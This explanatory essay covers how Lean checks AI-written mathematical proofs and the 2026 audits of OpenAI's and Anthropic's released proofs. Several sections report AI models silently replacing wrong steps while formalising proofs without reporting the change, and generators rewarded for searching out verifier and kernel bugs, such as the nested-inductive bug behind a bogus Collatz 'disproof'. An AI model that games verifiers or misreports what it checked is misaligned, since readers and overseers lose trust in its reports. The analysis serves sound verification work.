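The verifiers in DeepSeekMath-V2, QED and Aletheia are language models, so they can misread a proof just as its writer did. A formal proof checker instead applies fixed rules to every step. Its main weakness is that someone may have translated the mathematics into code incorrectly.

### How Lean checks a proof

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and the items of that type are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so the basic step in Hilbert's definition, getting B from A and "A implies B", amounts to applying that function to a proof of A. A proof that every $n$ has some property is a function that takes any $n$ and returns a proof for that $n$. To check a proof, the kernel works through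 the expression piece by piece and confirms that its type is the statement being proved.

People and models almost always write source code with commands such as "simplify this" or "apply that theorem". The elaborator, a larger program than the kernel, converts this code into these expressions, called proof terms. A fault in the elaborator does little harm if the kernel rejects the resulting bad term, so Lean's designers kept the kernel small. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), they were reacting to periodic reports of faults in Coq, an older system whose kernel had many interacting features.

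The kernel receives a proof term, a statement, and the definitions and theorems they rely on. It receives no prose, author's name or conversation, so it checks a language model's proof the same way as a mathematician's. Its rules are also about as safe as ordinary mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that mathematicians can translate set theory, the usual foundation of their subject, into a type theory like Lean's. They can also translate such a type theory back into set theory if they add some axioms about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in the type theory would also be a contradiction in the enlarged set theory.

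### The series example in Lean

In Lean, the false claim about series looks roughly like this:

```
theorem series_claim (a : ℕ → ℝ) (positive : ∀ n, 0 < a n)
    (converges : Summable a) :
    Tendsto (fun n : ℕ => n * a n) atTop (nhds 0) := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines introduce a sequence of positive real numbers whose sum converges, and the third states that $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), a beginner's introduction, calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal without proving anything.

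Someone who tries to replace `sorry` with the flawed argument gets stuck at its fourth sentence, which compares the sum of the $a_n$ with the sum of $c/n$. The comparison test in Lean's library needs a proof that $c/n \leq a_n$ for every $n$, or, in a more flexible version, for every $n$ beyond some point. This requires a function that takes any such $n$ and returns a proof of the inequality for that $n$. The argument provides only a function that takes a number $N$ and returns some $n$ beyond it, with a proof that the inequality holds there. The types differ, so Lean reports an error. Rewording the step doesn't help, because the claim is false.

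Adding `(decreasing : Antitone a)` to the assumptions would turn the code into Olivier's theorem, which does have a valid proof.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, recommends four questions about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
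4. Does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

To illustrate the first, he gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \geq 3$. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement still compiles because Lean allows false statements to be written down, and only a proof of it would fail.

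Someone would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A statement that differs from the intended one but is true and easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Most of Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős's questions proved statements of this kind, and the kernel would have accepted formal versions of them.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original at a glance. The comparison becomes hard when the statement depends on concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Experts check what goes into Mathlib, which according to Hales has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. But Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that, even without a proof, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is in Mathlib.

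Buzzard's other example is a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced by the AI company Axiom. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no general family. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

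That evidence helps detect only some errors. If a definition describes the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group is probably missing from the list. In that case, the theorem is false and has no valid proof. But if a definition counts too many groups as members of some family, or too few as simple, the theorem is still true but easier to prove, and Axiom's system could still have proved it. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule out errors of this second kind.

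Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code doesn't attempt the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

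### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Compiling a formal proof can be difficult in practice. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran it in an isolated environment because unknown code could in theory delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. He later compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few readers could repeat that, so most depend on someone else's report that the code compiled.

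A Lean file can build successfully without proving the theorem it displays. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that Lean code can define its own syntax and run arbitrary programs during elaboration. A line that looks like a familiar theorem may therefore reach the kernel as something else.

Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, mentions a cruder trick, which is to declare inconsistent variables just before a theorem. If a file assumes both that $x > 0$ and that $x < 0$, anything follows. An added axiom can have the same effect. Rute estimates that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", although a proof might reasonably assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a bogus proof appear as checked, although the proof's list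 of axioms revealed the problem.

Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator for these problems. The user writes a challenge file containing the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be. The solution goes in a separate file. In an example from the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge asks for a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. The solution supplies 38 and a one-word proof. If the solution proved only that 7 is less than `large`, Comparator would reject it.

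Comparator also rejects a solution that uses axioms outside a permitted list. The sample settings in Lean's documentation permit the three standard axioms behind most of Mathlib. If all the checks succeed, the tool guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, provided that the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and the other conditions in Lean's documentation hold.

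With a tool such as Comparator, a reader can ignore millions of lines of proof and study only the challenge file and the definitions it uses. But Comparator compares one piece of code with another, so if the generator writes both files, it can make the same mistake in each. The code for Lech's conjecture is among OpenAI's Comparator challenges, and passing that challenge correctly establishes Corollary 5.4 but does not prove the conjecture. The comparison is most useful when someone who knows the original problem writes the challenge before seeing any solution.

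### A false proof that the kernel accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule for halving even numbers and enlarging odd ones. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in a post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive types are nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for these.

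The outer type (here, the list) can have parameters that play no part in how its members are built. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. Someone could supply an invalid expression and use it to prove False, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement.

Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a repaired version the same day. De Moura calls the bug a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory, so the results that relate Lean's rules to set theory still hold.

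Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident, because the elaborator catches the invalid expression in ordinary code. An attacker needs a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. But according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, an attacker could also exploit the bug through Comparator. That makes it worse than a kernel bug fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, the earlier bug worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator avoids.

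### Kernels written separately

Comparator can also pass a proof to nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. Nanoda did not have the bug in nested types, but Kumar's "disproof" still passed a week-old version of nanoda that had an unrelated bug in a different check. That version accepted the invalid expression that Lean's kernel never inspected.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

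These two kernels had unrelated faults, unlike the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which failed together on random inputs because their programmers had made related mistakes. If each fault independently affected one random proof in a million, both kernels would fail together on about one in a trillion. That estimate doesn't apply if a generator can search for a proof that exploits both faults at once. Training that rewards a generator for every accepted proof would encourage such a search, as it would with any other verifier.

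A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel it was supposed to check. Lean4lean is a separate program in a different language, but its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, so the bug carried over. AI models with common training can share errors in a similar way.

Users now have many more kernels to choose from. Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, runs kernels written in Rust, Haskell, C# and assembly language on a shared set of tests. Lean's 2026 slides explain that using more than one kernel helps because disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Kernels may not finish checking large proofs, however. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the new kernel kiota checked all of Mathlib in 37 minutes but did not complete OpenAI's code on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

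A formal proof has an advantage here over a model's opinion of a prose proof, because anyone can rerun the same file through a repaired kernel, and a proof that exploits the old bug will fail. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps, provided both are up to date.

### When a model translates an argument

In most of the cases above, the question was whether a theorem is true. A mathematician may also want to know whether the prose proof is correct, because other people will read it, learn from it and cite its intermediate results. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean often can't determine this, and they distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation.

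In the easier task, the model gets a prose proof and a correct Lean translation of the theorem's statement. It succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of that statement that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. The harder task is to translate the whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition and statement, and also of every argument if the aim is to validate the proofs.

A model working on the easier task writes Lean code, checks it for errors and revises it until it compiles. If a step in the prose is wrong, a faithful translation of it won't compile, so this procedure encourages the model to replace the step with a different one that does.

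Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1.$$

ChatGPT-6 was given a wrong proof of a true theorem. The proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that both factors are nonnegative, but at $x = 0$ that product is −1, while $p(0) = 1$. The correct factorisation is $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, which is nonnegative for $x \geq -1$. When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorisation, and the code compiled even though the prose proof was wrong.

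They also gave the model a correct proof that the trace of $A^2$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix $A$. The prose proof changes to a basis in which $A$ is diagonal and writes the trace as the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The Lean proof skips the change of basis and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of $A$. Both proofs are valid, but Lean did not check the one in prose.

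The same thing could happen to the flawed series argument. Suppose a paper states Olivier's theorem correctly, with decreasing terms, but its proof is the argument that confuses "infinitely many" with "all large" and never uses the fact that the terms decrease. A model asked to formalise this paper can write the standard proof of Olivier's theorem in Lean. The kernel accepts it, and the paper appears with a flawed proof and a true statement that a proof of the theorem has been checked in Lean.

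Naik and colleagues saw models silently repair proofs while grading them, and a model translating a proof into code is rewarded for such repairs. If the proof is its own, the model has also seen the reasoning behind it and may formalise what it meant instead of what it wrote. If the formal statement isn't fixed in advance, the model may also carry its own misreading of the problem into that statement.

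People can test an argument by formalising it if they follow it closely. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests formalising a proof one is unsure of to see whether it breaks. His example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a group of mathematicians spent about a year and a half formalising a theorem because Peter Scholze wanted to be certain of the proof. When a step fails in such a project, the formalisers can report it, whereas a model that only has to make the code compile can replace the step without reporting the change.

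A possible remedy is to have a model translate the Lean proof back into prose and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must then check that the new prose matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original argument. Back-translation therefore can't guarantee that the Lean proof is faithful to the original, but it could still help a reader notice a changed step, much as a second verifier can find an error without being infallible.

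### Twenty-six textbooks

Translation from prose to code, the harder task, has had one large public trial. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of about 45,000 declarations. Their system checked the translations for faithfulness mostly by asking other AI models.

Lean experts who looked at the results were scathing. According to the researchers, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the part on algebraic geometry and found that the system had apparently proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Hales, by contrast, lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation.

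Bastounis and colleagues quote these comments from an online discussion in which nobody reports a systematic audit of all 26 books. The comments are still a serious warning about letting models judge other models' translations, but they don't show whether the judges shared the translators' misunderstandings or were just poor at the task.

A mistranslated definition in a library also affects every later result that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that formalisation done badly is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

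### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives a numbered list of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with integer coefficients. For some $e$, it defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

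The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an $n$ exists. If there is none, $r_e$ is not a number, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate. For $k \geq 9$, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide whether such an $n$ exists for every $e$, even if it could use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop, which no real program can do). They also show that more complicated definitions of the same kind can make the decision arbitrarily hard.

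Lean accepts the definition of $n_e$ even when no such number exists. For example, if $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$, then setting $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ makes $p_e$ zero for every $n$, so $n_e$ does not exist. The library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore assigns $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and the identity compiles.

The theorem rules out a translator that gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every possible text. It allows one that sometimes answers "unsure", or that writes the doubtful assumption into the code ("if such an $n$ exists, then…") and points it out. The same limit applies to human translators, who can't solve the halting problem either. The theorem also implies nothing about how often models mistranslate ordinary papers, where authors usually prove that the things they define exist. The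 default value of 0 is the greater danger in practice, because both models and readers can use such a definition without noticing the problem.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth in three dimensions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a large group of AI agents had found a case in which they do not. It published a prose paper and a Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

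According to an OpenAI account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents running on an internal model reached the result after about 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and describe two mismatches. The first concerns an operation $N$, which differentiates a periodic function of two variables in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the inverse of this operation by

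$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}},$$

where $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The closest theorem in the code has $m+5$ in place of $m+4$. It is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative of $F$.

The Lean proof requires one more derivative of $F$ than the paper's proof. To see why, we can split $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency $k$ has size at most a constant times $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies this by up to $|k|^m$, and by an earlier bound in the paper, inverting $N$ multiplies it by at most another constant times $|k|$. That leaves a constant times $|k|^{-3}$, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it applies a ready-made estimate that leaves $|k|^{-4}$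 instead. By this count the paper's bound looks right, but Lean has not checked it.

The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper bounds a term involving their pressures. Let $B_R$ measure the size of the difference between the two velocities, and $A_R$ the size of its gradient, both within a distance of about $R$. Apart from constant factors, the bounds in the paper and the code both contain the term $R^{-7/4}B_R^{3/4}$. The paper adds $(B_R^{1/2} + B_R^{3/2})/R$ to it, while the code adds $(1 + B_R^{1/2})(A_R + 1/R)/R$, which also depends on $A_R$.

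The paper cites a published theorem about the operator that recovers pressure from velocity. The code uses a simpler fact about that operator, but has to bring in the gradient to do so. The code's bound holds at every moment, not just at almost every moment as in the paper, so neither version is better in all respects.

These examples show that the code does not faithfully translate the whole paper, but they do not show that the theorem is false or that the paper contains a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and expressly make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. The bounds in the code are steps in a different proof, which the kernel has checked in full. Anyone who wants to cite the paper's bound with $m+4$ has to check it by other means.

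It is less clear that OpenAI promised a faithful translation. The description of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, refers to formalisations of the "results presented in" the paper. If this phrase covers only the main theorems, OpenAI completed the easier task and claimed no more, but if it also covers the lemmas, the mismatches contradict the description.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-6 Astra Ultra about the mismatches they suspected, and it located each one in just over three minutes. Judging by its name, this model is closely related to the one that wrote the Lean proof, so shared training evidently does not stop a model from finding such differences. But each prompt named the passage and suggested that something was wrong with it. It remains unknown how many mismatches the model would find without these hints, or how many it would report where none exist.

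### The paper or the code

OpenAI does not seem to have replied in public. In a Spanish-language blog post, *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, Villatoro (2026) responds that the comparison is unsurprising, because the prose is only an explanation and people need to validate the code. He read the 166-page paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanation incomplete in several places. He is certain that OpenAI's system wrote the paper after reading the Lean proof. If so, the mismatches are errors in describing the code rather than in translating the prose into code, and readers have the same reason to be careful with the paper.

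Villatoro goes too far in the other direction when he writes that a conceptual error in any one of more than 423,500 lines of code would destroy the proof, and that only a well-funded team of mathematicians can validate it. If the kernel works correctly, it will reject an invalid step on any line. A conceptual error can still survive in the theorem's statement or in the definitions it uses, so people need to read those, but they are a small part of the code's 94,719 declarations.

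The statement has caused a dispute. The theorems in the code allow an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's system chose both the force and the starting conditions. The official description of the prize problem includes this version, but Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Comparator could confirm that the code proves the forced version, but mathematicians must decide whether proving that version should earn the million-dollar prize.

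## Public releases of AI proofs in 2026 and how they were checked

Lean's tools help only if someone runs them and reads the formal statement, and when there is no code, someone has to read the paper. Between August and December 2026, companies, a mathematician and a public website released more AI-written proofs than any group of referees could have read beforehand, so outsiders did most of their checking after publication.

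### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results, including tighter bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Lean's kernel would reject a wrong step, but if the model misread a problem at the start, it could repeat the misreading in the argument, the manuscript and the Lean code.

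Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson taking responsibility for the correctness of the company's ten results. The mathematician Fournier-Facio says in the article that OpenAI should meet normal academic standards, and also wrote a paper that starts from one of the results.

The fullest account of the outside checking is by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, who went through 18 reports on the ten chapters. No report leaves a confirmed error in a main result standing. But the reports vary a lot in depth, and three chapters had only one each. A reviewer of the sphere-packing chapter, for instance, recalculated its central constant,

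$$\alpha_* = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(\frac{2\pi}{e}\right) \approx 0.6044,$$

without deriving all the estimates behind it again. A reviewer of a chapter on the volume of convex bodies asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews themselves, and state that they are not independent of the material.

One reviewer reported an error in a chapter on quantum games, but it came from the software that extracted the text from the PDF. One condition in the proof is that the average probability of losing one of the remaining rounds exceeds a threshold. The manuscript writes $W_i$ for winning round $i$ and $\overline{W_i}$ for losing it. The software dropped the bar, so the condition referred to winning instead of losing. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and one could even have built a counterexample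 to that formula. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

Several AI verifiers reading the same extracted text could all make this mistake, even if their training had nothing in common. Separating the verifier from the generator does not help when extraction damages the text before the verifier reads it.

Later theorems can also support a result without anyone reading its proof. One of the ten concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a lattice nearest to a given point. OpenAI proved that it is hard to find even an answer within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the true distance. A later preprint raises the factor to $n^{1/8-\varepsilon}$. Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so the preprint's theorem implies OpenAI's if it is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions.

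### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Any countable group $\Gamma$ defines an algebra of operators, $L(\Gamma)$, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups often give the same algebra. Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this never happens if $\Gamma$ is ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and has Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. That is, if $L(\Lambda) \cong L(\Gamma)$ for such a $\Gamma$, he conjectured that $\Lambda \cong \Gamma$.

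OpenAI's chapter gives an infinite family of pairwise non-isomorphic groups that have both properties and the same algebra. J. L. Nielsen has objected that the definitions in the formal version do not match the conjecture. If so, the kernel has checked a valid proof of a different theorem.

Suppose, as an invented example, that some code counted two algebras as isomorphic whenever a linear one-to-one correspondence exists between them, even if it doesn't preserve multiplication. This one definition would make the conjecture trivially false, because any two countably infinite groups would have "isomorphic" algebras.

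OpenAI does not seem to have answered the objection publicly. Sienicki and Sienicki's audit contains only one report on this chapter, which is favourable, but the audit does not discuss Nielsen's point. Whether the code matches the conjecture therefore remains in dispute.

The conjecture's status no longer depends on that dispute, because _ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity_ (Zhou, 2026) gives another counterexample. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement.

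Both counterexamples use groups of the form $D \rtimes H$, where $D$ is abelian (the order in which its elements are combined does not matter) and $H$ acts on $D$. The Fourier transform gives

$$L(D \rtimes H) \cong L^\infty(\widehat{D}) \rtimes H,$$

where $\widehat{D}$ is the set of characters of $D$, the functions into which a Fourier transform decomposes other functions. The right-hand side treats $\widehat{D}$ only as a space with a measure on which $H$ acts. The rule for multiplying characters plays no part, so some information about the group $D$ is lost.

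This already happens with groups of four elements. The cyclic group $\mathbb{Z}/4$ has elements of order four, which return to the identity only after four steps. Every element of $\mathbb{Z}/2 \times \mathbb{Z}/2$ returns after at most two, so the groups are different. But each has four characters, so both have the algebra $\mathbb{C}^4$.

OpenAI's basic pair relies on the same difference. In one group, every element of $D$ has order at most two, while in the other some elements of $D$ have order four. $H$ has no elements of finite order except the identity, so only one of the whole groups has elements of order four. Zhou uses the same $D$ and $H$ in both groups but changes how $H$ acts on $D$. A map that preserves the measure on $\widehat{D}$, but not its group structure, matches the two actions.

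Zhou worked independently of OpenAI's project, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the other counterexample. Common training may explain why both counterexamples use the same principle, but it is unlikely to have hidden an error there, because the Fourier step is standard and Zhou checked the argument. Lean also checked selected parts, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's counterexample.

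Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). This description supports the theorem in OpenAI's manuscript but does not address whether the code expresses that theorem.

Zhou gives only one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI claims infinitely many. Sorin Popa asked whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra, and MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, already records OpenAI's family as giving a negative answer. Nielsen's objection matters more for Popa's question than for Connes's conjecture, because Zhou's pair offers independent support only for the result on the conjecture.

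### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to share results. OpenAI also published Lean formalisations of many of the proofs, but the announcement describes no check of the remaining papers. Alex Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that the accompanying notes warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors and that the amount of verification varied.

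Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

With so many failed attempts, even a very good filter could let through a noticeable number of errors. If the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,600 of the problems and a filter accepted 1% of them, 36 of the 372 released results would be wrong, or about one in ten. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the 372, so nobody can calculate the real figure from it.

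OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October, less than 24 hours after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. It is unclear whether someone at OpenAI or an outside reader found the error. One of the withdrawn papers, on Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September in OpenAI's repository. If the error was already there on that date, it went uncorrected for 18 days before the release.

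OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson called this the normal process of revising research, and Leech and colleagues agree that such repairs are common in frontier mathematics.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal proof because about 55% of all the papers had no code. If the three had failed independently and code made no difference, there would have been about a 17% chance that none had code. The same sign error caused all three withdrawals, so they are closer to a single failure, which would have had a 55% chance of occurring in a paper without code if code made no difference. The better reason to trust the formalised papers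 is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the error.

Other papers also depend on each other. One gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This was a famous open version of a problem that Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, and Leech and colleagues found no confirmation of either. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 86%.

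### Reading and reusing the October code

Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. They knew of no one who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote on Xena that people had still not run all the tests he recommends on many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

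By his count, about 38 of the 290 formalisations (13%) do not attempt the main theorem. He suspects that OpenAI released the collection while some formalisations were unfinished. Within hours, a mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, looked like another example.

Some of the code held up well under outside scrutiny. One October result proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for a misleading definition. An outsider had also repeated the check.

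Other researchers have built on OpenAI's formal proofs. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) imports OpenAI's Lean versions of three lemmas into its own formalisation. This reuse requires the new code to compile with OpenAI's and gives the researchers a reason to read exactly what the lemmas state.

That paper also has a table showing which Lean declaration proves each statement and whether the formal version differs from the prose. For example, OpenAI's lemma applies only to graphs in which every point has at least seven connections, while the new paper's definition requires only five. According to the paper, the difference is harmless because every point in the graphs it uses has more than seven. The Navier–Stokes mismatches would have caused much less confusion if OpenAI had published a table like this.

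Some mathematicians do not want to help with the checking. In a statement on 7 October, a group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The group complained that nobody in the field had asked for the work and called the mass release a show of power. Fields Medallist Terence Tao shared the statement. If experts respond by ignoring the papers, fewer errors will be found, however many the papers contain.

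### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no human-readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish one.

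Outside checks started the same day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled the code, and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did too. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint certificate. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes it as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

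| Possible fault | How people checked for it |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | Sutherland and DeDeo each compiled it |
| The code proves a different statement | Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The official kernel has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, checked the exported proof |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof |

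Proving a checker sound, as in the last row, is a stronger safeguard than adding another kernel. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because part of its design was copied from that kernel. A soundness proof rules out every bug that would let the checker accept a false proof, including copied ones. It does not cover faults outside the checker, such as a hardware error, but those are unlikely to affect several programs on different machines in the same way.

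Earlier human work did much to speed up the certification. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared. In that statement, if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros $-2, -4, -6, \dots$, then the real part of $s$ is $1/2$. It excludes $s = 1$ because the zeta function is undefined there, while the function in Lean must have a value.

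The new code also has Mathlib as its only direct dependency. Nobody had to read thousands of lines of AI-written definitions to understand the theorem's statement, as they would for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Comparator was also new, having launched in June according to Lean's list of announcements.

The certificate covers Mathlib's statement of the classical hypothesis, which concerns only the zeta function. The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, and a certificate for it would need its own comparison of statements. OpenAI's October paper claims that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The classical result confirms this, since it shows that every such zero has real part $1/2$. The paper also makes the 7/8 claim for the larger family, which the certificate does not confirm.

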